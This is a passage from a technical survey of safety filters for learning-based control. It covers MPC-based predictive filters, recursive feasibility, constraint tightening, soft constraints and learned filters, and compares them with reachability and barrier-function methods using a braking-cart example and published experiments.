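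The safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 if a plan exists whose first action is a, and the filter executes the closest action with φ = 1. Krasowski and colleagues call this correction action projection. The safe set consists of all states from which a plan exists, but nobody computes it. Engineers supply only the terminal set, which the search over N steps extends.

### Why a plan always exists

The filter must not steer the system into a state from which the MPC problem has no solution. An MPC problem is recursively feasible if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Schoellig and colleagues give the usual condition for this, which is that the terminal set Ω_T is control invariant, meaning that some controller π_T keeps the system in Ω_T once it is there.

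Suppose the filter has found the plan â₀, …, â_{N−1} with states ŝ₀, …, ŝ_N. It executes â₀, and since the model is exact, the next state is ŝ₁. Now drop the first action and append one action of the terminal controller:

â₁, â₂, …, â_{N−1}, π_T(ŝ_N).

This sequence again has N actions. The first N − 1 lead through ŝ₂, …, ŝ_N, which satisfy the constraints because they were part of the old plan. The last action is taken in Ω_T and keeps the system there, because the set is invariant under π_T. The shifted sequence is therefore a valid plan. By induction, if the filter has a valid plan at the start, it has one at every later step, and the system never enters the failure set.

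Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the terminal controller can keep the system within the constraints forever after it enters the terminal set Ω_T, even if it later leaves Ω_T, so the set need not be invariant. For a drone, Ω_T could be all heights above 1.5 m, from which a simple controller can make the drone descend gently without touching the ground. If Ω_T is not invariant, the state appended to the old plan may lie outside it, and the problem with N steps may have no solution. The filter then solves the problem with N − 1 steps, for which the tail of the old plan is a solution. If necessary, it continues with N − 2 steps and so on. When no steps are left, the system is in Ω_T and the terminal controller takes over. As soon as the full problem has a solution again, the agent can regain influence.

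### When the solver fails or runs late

For linear dynamics with polytopes as constraint and terminal sets, the problem is a quadratic program, and a solver can find the optimum. For nonlinear dynamics, the problem is generally non-convex, so a solver can stop at a poor local solution, fail to find any solution even though one exists, or run out of time.

Any plan that satisfies the constraints is safe, even if it is a poor local solution, because the safety proof does not assume that the plan is optimal. The only drawback of a poor solution is that it changes the agent's action more than a better one would. A good implementation starts the solver from the shifted plan, which already satisfies the constraints.

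If the solver doesn't find a solution in time, the layer executes the next action of the stored plan, and after the last one it switches to the terminal controller. It must never forward the agent's unchecked action. Replaying the plan is as safe as solving again if there are no disturbances, but disturbances make the system drift away from the planned states, so the stored actions alone are then not enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that a tracking controller could correct the drift, but their algorithm solves the shortened problem instead, which it can't do if the solver itself has failed. A guarantee against late solutions therefore requires implementing the tracking controller as well.

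### The horizon and the terminal set on the cart

For the undisturbed cart at (5, 4), the simplest terminal set contains the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. The plan must keep d ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and the acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s². Another choice is the set of states with v²/2 ≤ d, from which the cart can stop within distance d at half its maximum deceleration. The table shows which first actions each version of the filter allows.

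| Planned steps | Terminal set v = 0 | Terminal set v²/2 ≤ d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | −2 m/s² |
| 3 | none | −2 to −1.38 m/s² |
| 4 | −2 m/s² | −2 to −1.00 m/s² |
| 5 or more | −2 to −1.00 m/s² | −2 to −1.00 m/s² |

Full braking slows the cart by 1 m/s per step, so with v = 0 as the terminal set, a cart moving at 4 m/s cannot stop in three steps. Four steps are enough only if the cart brakes fully in all of them. A fifth step leaves the agent some freedom. With the larger terminal set, the plan doesn't have to bring the cart to rest, so fewer steps give the same result.

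At (5, 4), a horizon longer than five steps doesn't help because the distance to the wall is now the limit, but it does help in other states. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the agent can safely accelerate at +2 m/s² for one period. The cart would then be moving at 5 m/s and need five periods of full braking to stop, so a filter with five steps and the terminal set v = 0 rejects the action, while one with six steps accepts it. The horizon should cover the agent's action plus the longest braking manoeuvre from the speeds the system is meant to reach.

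The limit of −1.00 m/s² is slightly stricter than the exact limit of about −0.94 m/s². After one period at −1 m/s², the cart is 3.125 m from the wall and moving at 3.5 m/s. Three periods of full braking reduce its speed to 0.5 m/s. A fourth would make the planned speed negative, violating the constraint v ≥ 0, so the plan brakes at only 1 m/s² in the last period and the cart travels 12.5 cm. The real cart could keep braking fully, stop after a quarter of a second and travel only 6.25 cm. The plan cannot represent this manoeuvre because it holds each acceleration for a whole period and the linear model does not keep a braking cart at rest once it stops. Adding this behaviour to the model would give the exact limit, but the problem would no longer be a quadratic program.

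The polytope with corners at whole speeds also allowed −1.00 m/s². The two results agree because the states from which an N-step plan to rest exists are exactly the part of that polytope with speeds up to N m/s. An engineer could store the polytope for the cart, but computing it for a larger system, such as the chain of five pendulums, can take too long. The filter avoids this computation because it never has to construct the set.

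If the agent keeps proposing +2 m/s², the filter executes −1, −2, −2, −2 and −1 m/s², and the cart comes to rest touching the wall. The filter makes the smallest possible correction now, even if this forces much larger ones later. A designer can include later corrections in the objective so that the filter brakes earlier, but this requires guessing what the agent will propose at those later steps.

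### Tightened constraints and tubes

Like a single simulated trajectory, this plan leaves no margin for disturbances. A robust filter therefore plans with the undisturbed model but requires a safety margin that grows along the plan, because later states are more uncertain. Engineers call this constraint tightening.

The margin can be smaller than the total effect of all future disturbances, because the filter will measure the state and correct its plan at every step. Suppose the cart's disturbance is at most ±0.2 m/s². In one period it can change the speed by 0.1 m/s, and 0.2 m/s² of additional braking in the next period removes this error. The designer can therefore tighten the problem as follows:

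- After the first action, the plan may brake at no more than 1.8 m/s², which leaves 0.2 m/s² for corrections.
- The planned distance to the wall after i steps must be at least 0.05i − 0.022 m.

With these corrections, the speed error never exceeds 0.1 m/s, but the distance error can grow by 5 cm per step. For a five-step plan, the margin is 22.8 cm, including 3 mm for the speed error remaining at the end. Without corrections, the distance error alone could reach 62.5 cm. At (5, 4), the filter now allows actions up to −1.53 m/s², close to the exact limit of −1.46 m/s² for this disturbance.

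A longer horizon can make such a filter worse. With ten steps, the planned cart is at rest for the last few steps, but the margin keeps growing to 47.8 cm, and the largest allowed action falls to −1.78 m/s². The designer could stop increasing the margin once the planned cart is at rest, since the disturbance doesn't move a cart at rest.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use a general rule of the same kind. Write every constraint as an inequality with 1 on the right-hand side. At step i of the plan, the filter replaces the 1 by 1 − ε_i, where

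ε_i = ε(1 + √ρ + (√ρ)² + … + (√ρ)^{i−1}).

The parameter ε sets the size of the tightening. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a tracking controller can remove a deviation from the plan. If the controller removes deviations almost at once, ρ is near 0 and the tightening stays close to ε. If ρ is near 1, the tightening grows by almost ε per step, as the margin does on the cart.

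This growth can leave almost none of the original constraint range. In the pendulum experiment, with ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, the formula gives ε₅₀ = 0.988. The last planned state may therefore use only about 1% of the original range, and a terminal set of ±30° shrinks to less than ±0.5°. In the drone experiment, with ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the tightening reaches only 20% at the last step.

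A tube is the region around the planned trajectory in which the real system can be. In tube MPC, the designer fixes a tracking controller in advance, computes a set of deviations that the system never leaves under it, and tightens all constraints by this set. For the cart, one can choose a controller that removes the effect of each disturbance within two steps. The distance error then never exceeds 5 cm, however long the plan is, but the corrections can require up to 0.6 m/s², which leaves only 1.4 m/s² for the plan. At that deceleration a cart needs 5.7 m to stop from 4 m/s, so this filter finds no plan at (5, 4). A stronger tracking controller makes the tube thinner but leaves less of the actuator's range for the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger judge tubes either harder to compute or more conservative than their own tightening in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), an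 earlier version of their paper. Tubes remain in use, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), where an additional controller keeps the reachable sets of a learned model small.

The error of a model learned from data varies from state to state. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add a constraint that keeps the plan in regions where the estimated model error is below a limit. The filter evaluates the error estimate along the plan while it searches, so it needs no map of these regions. They prove that the system then satisfies all constraints at all times with a chosen probability. The proof shows that suitable values of ε and the error limit exist if the error estimate changes slowly enough between states, but the exact bounds are difficult to compute. In their experiments, they choose the values by simulating models drawn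 from the estimated distribution, so the guarantee depends on how well these samples cover the real system.

### Experiments with pendulums, drones and cars

In the first test, a simulated pendulum has to swing from hanging to upright (180°) without passing 190°. The filter plans 50 steps of 0.02 s. Wabersich and Zeilinger report that a general-purpose solver ran in real time, meaning under 20 ms per step. Without the filter, the learning policy clearly violated the limits. With a model fitted to ten data points from near the hanging position, the filter allowed only cautious movements. With 18,000 data points from these first trials, it allowed a complete swing-up. The earlier version of the paper used a plan of 20 steps of 0.05 s and a limit of 185°, and the pendulum reached the top after eight episodes without a violation.

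The second test used a simulated quadrotor, modelled with ten state variables and three inputs. The quadrotor had to learn to approach a point 20 cm above the ground while staying above 17.5 cm and keeping its vertical speed below 1 m/s. The terminal set required a height of at least 1.5 m, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. Over 240 learning episodes, the quadrotor touched the ground many times without the filter but satisfied the constraints in every episode with it, although the design only aimed to satisfy them with 90% probability.

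The drone's optimisation problem has about 20 × (10 + 3) = 260 variables, which is manageable, unlike a grid over ten state variables. Solvers that exploit the problem's step-by-step structure take time roughly proportional to the horizon N.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle et al., 2021) tests the filter on a miniature race car, where it must keep the car on the track whatever inputs a learned controller or a human driver requests. The filter plans 60 steps ahead and runs at 80 Hz, so each solution has to be ready within 12.5 ms. It meets this deadline using acados, a software package for fast nonlinear MPC. This is stronger evidence of practicality than the simulations, because on a real car the filter has to run in real time with a model that never matches the car exactly.

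Later work applies the filter to harder driving tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) combines it with reinforcement learning for a drifting vehicle, whose tyres slide at the limit of their grip. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses policies that propose several manoeuvres at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A filter that tracks only the most likely manoeuvre may keep steering towards a side that turns out to be blocked. Filtering every manoeuvre separately avoids this but requires one optimisation per manoeuvre at each step. The paper instead combines all manoeuvres in one objective, which is small if the plan is close to any of them. In its simulations, the filters plan 10 or 20 steps (1 to 2 seconds) ahead. In one episode with a blocking wall, the unfiltered policy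 followed its initial preference for the right side and collided after about five seconds.

Avoiding violations doesn't ensure that the agent performs well. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano et al. found that an agent trained without a filter tracked its path poorly when it flew a real Crazyflie drone with one.

### Moving obstacles

The proof of recursive feasibility shifts the old plan by one step. Moving obstacles can invalidate this proof because they may block the rest of the plan or make the terminal set unsafe.

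Set-based predictions solve the first problem. If the filter assumes at each step that an obstacle could be anywhere its maximum speed allows, a new measurement can only rule out positions that the old prediction included, so a plan that avoided all the old positions also avoids those that remain.

The terminal set is harder. It now depends on time, and the invariance condition becomes

for every s ∈ Ω_T(t) there is an allowed action a with f(s, a, 0) ∈ Ω_T(t + 1).

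Suppose the wall in the cart example is the front of a vehicle approaching at 0.5 m/s. The vehicle will hit a cart at rest 1 m away after two seconds, and because the cart cannot reverse, no state satisfies the condition forever. The designer has to weaken the requirement, for instance to passive safety, under which a collision doesn't count as the cart's failure if the cart is stationary.

Even if a usable terminal set exists, it still has to be computed for the current traffic. Wang and Althoff's motorway layer does this online, but it was too slow for real driving. Krasowski and colleagues therefore still seem right to doubt that there is a straightforward general solution.

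A related problem can arise even on a static track, because the terminal set of Tearle and colleagues is invariant only where the track's curvature is constant. When the end of the plan moves from a straight into a bend, the appended action may take the state out of the set. They soften the track and terminal constraints so that the optimisation still returns a plan, but their proof doesn't cover these transitions.

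### Soft constraints

A disturbance that exceeds the assumed bound can leave a robust filter without a feasible plan, and any disturbance can do the same to a filter without margins. Suppose the undisturbed version of the cart's filter executes −1 m/s² at (5, 4), and a gust adds 0.1 m/s² for one period. The cart is now 3.11 m from the wall and moving at 3.55 m/s. It needs 3.15 m to stop, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution.

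With soft constraints, the solver still returns a reasonable action when no safe one exists. The designer replaces d ≥ 0 with d ≥ −ξ, where ξ ≥ 0 is the permitted violation, and adds a penalty such as λ₁ξ + λ₂ξ² to the objective. After the gust, the filter brakes fully for three periods, but the cart still hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s.

The penalty has to be large enough, or the filter will accept a violation even when it could avoid one. Suppose the agent proposes +2 at (5, 4), the filter plans five steps, and λ₂ = 0. For first actions between −1 and 0 m/s², the plan ends a + 1 metres behind the wall, so the filter minimises

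(a − 2)² + λ₁(a + 1).

With λ₁ = 4, the minimum is at a = 0, so the filter lets the cart coast, after which it can no longer stop. With λ₁ ≥ 6, the minimum is at a = −1, the same action as with hard constraints. Schoellig and colleagues describe this property as an exact penalty, meaning that in convex problems a sufficiently large linear term ensures that violations occur only when the hard constraints have no solution. A quadratic term alone doesn't have this property, because its slope is zero at ξ = 0 and a small violation adds almost nothing to the objective. How large λ₁ must be depends on the state and the agent's action, so the designer should set it well above the largest value needed in tests.

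In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) develop a recovery method based on soft constraints. They introduce an auxiliary soft-constrained problem that has a solution at every step and prove that its optimal value acts as a control barrier function. The resulting controller steers the system back towards the states in which the original filter has a plan. The proof requires slightly tightened constraints and a barrier function for the terminal set. Recovery makes sense for constraints that a system can briefly violate, such as a temperature limit, but not for a cart that can no longer stop before it reaches a wall.

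### Replacing the solver with a network

If the optimisation is too slow for the hardware, engineers can solve it offline for many states and proposed actions and train a neural network on the solutions. The network runs in a short, fixed time. But it has to learn a function of both the state and the agent's proposed action, and near the edge of the safe set a small error can turn a safe action into an unsafe one.

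The source of the training examples therefore matters. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a classical condition for optimal control to generate trajectories along the boundary of the safe set, where the filter has to intervene. This helped most with little data and long horizons. The learned filter also ran in a real car while a driver tried to race around an oval track. It slowed the car ahead of a turn and, close to the edge of the track, added up to 0.6 radians (34°) to the driver's steering request. In one segment where the driver failed to take the turn, the filter kept the car on the track. The test shows that the learned filter intervenes early, as intended, but a few laps are not enough to bound its failure rate.

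*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the optimisation problem but uses reinforcement learning to set its coefficients. The resulting filter is a small quadratic program that needs no explicit model at runtime. The paper compares it with an ordinary neural network and the original predictive filter on a double integrator, a system of four water tanks and a cart-pole. A small quadratic program has far fewer parameters than a typical network and a structure that engineers can analyse, so it is more realistic to prove properties of the filter.

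The layer can also use a network without relying on it to be correct. The network outputs a whole plan instead of a single action, and the layer simulates the plan and checks it against the tightened constraints and the terminal set. For the cart, this takes five evaluations of the model and no search. If the plan passes, it is as safe as one from a solver, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the plan was produced. If it fails, the layer continues with the stored plan and its tracking controller. Errors in the network cause unnecessary interventions, but they cannot make the layer accept an unsafe plan.

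## Choosing among the four methods

All four methods accept an action only if every possible next state lies in a robust safe set Ω, but they differ in how the layer represents Ω. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish sets that engineers compute explicitly, those described by a barrier function, and those that remain implicit. A state belongs to an implicit set if the layer can find a backup trajectory from it into a small terminal set. Stored polytopes and Hamilton-Jacobi value functions describe Ω for all states in advance. Online reachability analysis and MPC-based filters never construct Ω and only check whether the next state belongs to it.

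### When the methods coincide

Suppose there is no disturbance, and that online reachability analysis and the predictive filter use the same model, the same horizon of N steps and the same terminal set Ω_T, which is invariant under the fallback controller. Let Ω_b contain the states from which the fallback controller reaches Ω_T within N steps without a failure, and let Ω_N contain the states from which any plan of N steps does. Then

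Ω_T ⊆ Ω_b ⊆ Ω_N ⊆ Ω*.

The second inclusion holds because the fallback manoeuvre is one of the possible plans. The third holds because a system that reaches Ω_T can stay safe forever. A layer that stores only Ω_T is therefore the most restrictive, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds Ω*, is the least restrictive. The cart's predictive filter departs slightly from this order because its model is linear.

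The inclusions become equalities in several limiting cases. Hsu and colleagues point out that model predictive shielding becomes the least restrictive Hamilton-Jacobi filter if its terminal set is Ω* and its fallback controller is optimal. Its check then fails only when the proposed action leads directly out of Ω*. A predictive filter with N = 1 is a containment check that executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the designer fixes all of a predictive filter's actions after the first to those of the fallback controller, the filter accepts the same actions as model predictive shielding. Kim and colleagues show that model predictive shielding is gatekeeper with a single switching time.

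A longer horizon enlarges Ω_N. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² and must be at rest by the end of a plan of 30 steps of 0.05 s. The vehicle can stop within the plan from at most 30 · 0.05 · 5 = 7.5 m/s, so Ω_N is the maximal safe set cut off at that speed. The paper states that Ω_N converges to Ω* as the horizon grows, but this holds only if the system can reach the terminal set from every safe state. If a drone's terminal set lies in one room and the door is closed, Ω_N excludes the safe states in the next room however long the horizon is.

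According to Hsu and colleagues, the Hamilton-Jacobi value function is a valid barrier function for Ω* where it is continuously differentiable. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* describes a form between the two, the control barrier value function, which weights margins exponentially over time. The weighting lets the value fall while the system is far from failure, as a barrier condition does.

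Designers can therefore combine parts of different methods. They could compute a value function for a simplified model, use it to define the terminal set of a predictive filter and keep a braking manoeuvre as the stored plan.

### The methods side by side

The first column of the table includes control barrier functions.

| | Precomputed invariant set | Online reachability analysis | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Filter based on MPC |
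|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline work | construct the set and its controller, or a barrier function | design a fallback controller and a terminal set | solve for the value function, in seconds to hours | compute the terminal set, its controller and the margins |
| Online work | a containment test or a small program with a one-step condition | reachable sets over the whole fallback manoeuvre | evaluate the stored function | an optimisation over N steps, usually non-convex for nonlinear dynamics |
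| Dynamics | easiest for linear systems; the usual barrier program needs dynamics linear in the action | nonlinear, if the program can bound its approximation errors | general nonlinear | linear or nonlinear |
| State variables | up to 20 in computing the set, far fewer if the test needs its faces | 4 to 10 in the examples above | 4 to 6 on a grid | 10 in the drone simulation |
| Disturbances | bounded, included in the set | bounded, widen the reachable sets | bounded, treated as an opponent | bounded, covered by tightened constraints |
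| New or moving obstacles | need a new set or extra state variables | enter as predicted positions | need extra state variables, unless their motion is known in advance | enter as constraints on the plan |
| Main causes of conservatism | a small or badly shaped set, a strict barrier condition | a weak fallback, over-approximation | a disturbance bound that is too large | a short horizon, a small terminal set, growing margins |
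| Typical ways to lose the guarantee | an obstacle inside the set, no action that meets the barrier condition, changes between samples | no terminal set, a late result without a stored manoeuvre | a grid or learning error that makes the value too high | a solver failure without a stored plan and tracking controller |

All four guarantees also fail if a real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. For online reachability and predictive filters, moving obstacles can make the terminal set unsafe.

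On the cart, the methods allow almost the same actions. The next table gives the largest acceleration each accepts at (5, 4), in m/s².

| Method | No disturbance | Disturbance of ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment in the exact safe set | −0.94 | −1.46 |
| Containment in a polytope | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Barrier condition with α = 2 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Online reachability analysis with full braking as the fallback | −0.94 | −1.46 |
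| Hamilton-Jacobi value function | −0.94 | −1.46 |
| Filter based on MPC with five steps | −1.00 | −1.53 |

A method's settings have a larger effect than the choice of method. With the disturbance, a ten-step horizon lowered the predictive filter's limit to −1.78 m/s², and a fixed tube left the filter without a plan. A gentler fallback lowered the limit of online reachability analysis to −1.8 m/s² under the same disturbance. The barrier condition is also unsafe in some other states at this control period.

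When the agent proposes +2 m/s² and there is no disturbance, the predictive filter and the barrier condition brake at 1 m/s², while a layer that switches to the fallback brakes at 2 m/s². The cart is an easy case for all of these layers because the best fallback is obvious and two variables fully describe the cart's state.

### Direct comparisons

Hess and colleagues simulate nearly the same problem with three filters. Their vehicle starts 8 m from a wall at 6 m/s, under a controller that never brakes, and needs 3.6 m to stop. The switching filter waits until about 3.6 m remain and then brakes at the full 5 m/s². The predictive filter behaves almost identically, although its designer specified only that the plan must end at rest. The barrier filter, with α = 2, has to start braking when

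−5 + 10d/6 − 6 < 0,

which is at a distance of 6.6 m. It brakes more gently but takes control from the agent much earlier. A designer who measures comfort would prefer the barrier filter, and one who measures intervention rate would prefer either of the others.

Wang and Althoff compared their reachability layer with a barrier-function layer from an earlier paper by Wang. They tested whether each layer could keep a car safe on German motorways while it received random actions, using planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 s. With the barrier layer, the car caused collisions or left the road more often as the horizon grew, but with the reachability layer it did neither at any horizon.

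The two layers also predict traffic differently, which is probably the main reason. The barrier layer assumes that vehicles ahead stay in their lanes and may brake as hard as possible. In one scenario, this prediction was adequate for 0.4 s, but after 1 s it missed a vehicle that had changed lanes. The reachability layer's set of legal movements included the lane change. Wang had also designed the barrier layer for a single step. To extend it, Wang and Althoff had to estimate future states to keep the optimisation convex. The study therefore shows that a layer planning seconds ahead needs to allow for lane changes, but leaves open how a barrier function would perform with the same set-based predictions.

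In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, Safari and Hoagg (2026) tested four methods on a simulated ground robot with four state variables. The robot had to cross a walled area with 46 round obstacles. Ten starting positions and ten goals gave 100 tasks, each with a 20 s time limit.

Safari and Hoagg's own method, FlowBarrier, applies a barrier condition to a whole planned trajectory of up to 4 s. The trajectory must end in a backup set, where the distance to the obstacles is at least v²/4, the same stopping distance as the cart's. At each step, one quadratic program adjusts the action, the rest of the plan and the length of the horizon. The program can shorten the horizon when the constraints are hard to satisfy, and they prove that this guarantees a solution until the horizon reaches zero, when the backup controller takes over.

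| Method | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Violated a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Planner with a backup barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |
| Planner with a plain barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |

The published counts for the backup barrier filter add up to 99. All eight violations occurred when the plain filter's quadratic program had no solution. The other three methods require a trajectory that ends in the backup set, so they always keep an escape route. The comparison between the two filters is the most useful for choosing a safety layer, since both correct the same planner on the same map. The large difference in stuck robots is mostly between methods that plan the route and enforce safety in one optimisation and methods that correct a separate planner, so it is little help in choosing a filter for a reinforcement learning agent.

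FlowBarrier also had the shortest computing time. But the simulation had no disturbances, and the proof assumes an exact model and a known environment. Safari and Hoagg mention that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability could compute the maximal safe set for a robot this simple. They did not include it in the comparison, so the results do not show how much of that set each method uses.

In *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis*, Li (2021) simulated a Dubins car, a vehicle model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to drive around one circular obstacle to reach a goal. Li applied no disturbance because the classical control barrier function method doesn't handle disturbances. The car reached the goal without a collision under both Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the barrier method. This was an easy test because the car, moving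 at speed 1 and turning at up to 3 radians per second, could turn in a circle of radius 1/3, while the obstacle's radius was 2.

Li's discussion of how to handle several obstacles is more informative than the simulation. In the Hamilton-Jacobi method, a designer merges all obstacles into one failure set and solves the same problem. A barrier filter often has one condition per obstacle, and there may be no action that satisfies all of them. Merging the conditions into one smooth function avoids such conflicts, but it does not guarantee that the brakes are strong enough to enforce the merged condition.

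### Why few results transfer

In these studies' comparisons, the layers corrected random actions, a planner or a simple controller, not a trained reinforcement learning agent. The intervention rate depends heavily on what the layer corrects, so the same filter could intervene constantly with an untrained agent and almost never with a cautious one.

The fallback matters just as much, as gatekeeper's advantage in the hallway test showed. Computing times depend on the implementation. Wang and Althoff ran their code partly in Python on a server, while Safari and Hoagg used compiled code on a laptop. The methods also differ considerably in how they handle disturbances, but three of the studies (Li, Safari and Hoagg, and Hess and colleagues' example) leave disturbances out.

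A more useful benchmark would give every method the same model, disturbance bound, terminal set and agent. It would also include a reference for how permissive a safety layer could be. Kim and colleagues computed the maximal safe set of a system with four state variables using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and compared their three filters with it. This reference isn't available for large systems, where designers most need the comparison.

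### Where experts disagree

Researchers disagree about whether to store a safe set or plan online. Hess and colleagues favour predictive filters mainly because, they say, explicitly computed sets are often conservative or intractable. But a containment test has a reliable upper limit on its computing time, which a nonlinear optimisation lacks, and this matters for systems as fast as the electric motor of Wabersich and colleagues. Engineers can also inspect a stored set before deployment, although Hess and colleagues warn that certifying it may take as much work as validating the controller it supervises.

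As a compromise for changing environments, engineers can verify a set offline for a predefined free region and have the runtime layer check that no obstacle has entered the region. This works well for a robot arm in a cell but wastes space in dense traffic. Online planning is worth its extra complexity mainly when the constraints change, so a stored set is the better choice when they are fixed.

The dispute over learned filters is harder to settle. They scale to systems for which nobody can compute a safe set, but they come without a proof. A risk formula from industrial safety standards helps to compare the two positions. Hess and colleagues write the risk as

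R · P(critical event) · P(loss of control) · P(severe harm),

where R is the rate of hazardous behaviour and each probability is conditional on the event before it. A safety layer mainly lowers the probability of losing control. A proof reduces it to zero as long as its assumptions hold, so the remaining risk is the chance that they fail. A learned filter reduces it by an amount that engineers have to measure, as Tabbara and colleagues did in their overtaking test.

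A proof also depends on statistics if its disturbance bounds come from data, but engineers can detect and explain a violated bound more easily than an error in a large network. A usable proof should therefore take priority over a learned filter. If no such proof exists, a learned filter with a measured failure rate is better than no filter, as long as the consequences of the remaining failures are acceptable.

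Hsu and colleagues suggest combining the two. A network learns the fallback controller, and at runtime the layer computes the reachable set under that controller before accepting an action. The network's errors then cause only unnecessary interventions, as with a network that proposes whole plans. However, the online computation may be too slow or too imprecise for the systems that need learning most.

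Researchers also disagree about how to model people's behaviour. A robot that assumes everyone nearby might try to collide with it may never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Adaptive filters narrow the range of assumed behaviour to fit what the robot has observed. Hsu and colleagues note that this usually loses the guarantee of safety for all time unless the designer adds assumptions about how people behave.

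### A decision procedure

A designer can start with these questions, in this order.

1. **Do the constraints change during operation?** If new or moving obstacles would need many extra state variables, go to question 4.
2. **Can a grid represent the system?** With up to about four state variables, or six with enough memory, use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Try to split larger systems into independent parts first.
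3. **Can engineers construct a safe set another way?** If so, store it and use a containment check, or a barrier condition on the next state for smoother corrections. If not, continue.
4. **Is there a simple fallback that works from most of the states the task requires?** If so, use online reachability analysis. If the escape route varies with the situation, use a predictive filter that searches for one.
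5. **Can the layer finish on time with a usable model?** If not, simplify the model and cover the difference with a larger disturbance bound. If that leaves too little room for the task, use a learned filter and treat its guarantee as statistical.

**A drone in an empty room.** The walls are fixed, so the first question leads to the second. A common model of a drone near hover has ten state variables, too many for one grid. With 50 grid points per variable, that grid would need almost 10¹⁷ values. Li cites work that splits such a model into smaller parts. Each horizontal direction has four variables (position, speed, tilt and tilt rate), and the vertical direction has two. At the same resolution, the three parts need about 12.5 million values in total, or 100 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

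The designer should use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability here, with the value functions as barrier functions to avoid chattering. The disturbance bound must cover draughts and any coupling between the directions that the split ignores. If people may enter the room, the constraints change and the designer needs an online method. Hovering is then not always a safe final state, because someone could walk into the drone.

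For **a car in traffic**, other vehicles constantly change the constraints, so the procedure leads to question 4. Braking is a good fallback behind a slower vehicle, but in other situations the car may need a different trajectory. Wang and Althoff's combination of reachability analysis and trajectory optimisation fits this case, but it needs to run faster for real driving.

The designer also needs a separate response to drivers who break the rules. In Wang and Althoff's layer, the car follows the last verified trajectory to its end, then brakes fully if a vehicle ahead is too close or accelerates fully if the danger comes from behind. Wang and Althoff chose this emergency planner for its simplicity, and a car on public roads would need a better one. A cruise control that only keeps its distance in one lane has just three state variables, the gap and the two cars' speeds, so a precomputed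 value function is enough.

A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has about 36 state variables, 18 for its position and joint angles and 18 for their speeds. Its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. A grid over this many variables is too large to compute, and reachable sets for the whole body are likely to be too loose. Stopping mid-stride can also make the robot fall.

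The designer should therefore separate collisions from balance. To avoid collisions, the layer can treat the robot's body as a slow ground vehicle and use online reachability analysis, with a margin for how far the body deviates from the planned path. Standing on all four feet is a reasonable terminal set. For balance, a learned filter is the realistic choice. Hsu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that stays upright when kicked. It uses a fallback policy trained against a second network that searches for the worst disturbances. The collision guarantee holds only while the robot stays on its feet and within the margin, so the balance filter's failure rate limits the whole system's safety.

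## Correcting the action and training the agent with the layer in place

Whichever method verifies the actions, the layer needs a rule for what to execute when the check fails. Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing rules into replacement, projection and masking. All three output only actions with φ(s, a) = 1, so the choice among them doesn't affect safety, only how well the system performs its task and how easily the agent learns.

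### Replacement, projection and masking

Replacement discards a rejected action and executes another one, ψ(s), which depends only on the state:

a_exec = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and a_exec = ψ(s) otherwise.

The designer can use the fallback controller's action as ψ(s) or let the layer draw a safe action at random.

Projection, the usual correction in filters based on barrier functions and on MPC, executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

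a_exec = the action b that minimises |b − a|² subject to φ(s, b) = 1.

Masking restricts the agent's choice beforehand. If the agent chooses from a finite list, the mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s).

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a mask that squeezes the whole range of actions, from a_min to a_max, into the safe range from b_min to b_max:

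a_exec = b_min + (a − a_min)(b_max − b_min)/(a_max − a_min).

With several actuators, the formula applies to each one separately, so the set of safe actions has to be a box. Krasowski and colleagues also require this box to have the same centre as the full range, although the formula works without this requirement.

For the undisturbed cart at (5, 4), the safe actions run from −2 to −0.94 m/s². If an untrained agent draws its proposals uniformly from −2 to +2 m/s², the layer rejects 73% of them.

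| Correction | +2 becomes | −1 becomes | Executed actions of the untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, sampled | a random safe action | −1 | spread evenly over the safe range |
| Replacement, fallback | −2 | −1 | 73% at exactly −2 |
| Projection | −0.94 | −1 | 73% at exactly −0.94 |
| Masking | −0.94 | −1.73 | spread evenly over the safe range |

Sampling and masking look alike here only because the agent has not yet learned to favour any actions. Once it favours high accelerations, masking maps them to the highest safe ones, while sampling still returns a random safe action. Sampling therefore makes the agent explore more and exploit less of what it has learned. Masking preserves what the agent has learned to favour but also changes proposals that were already safe.

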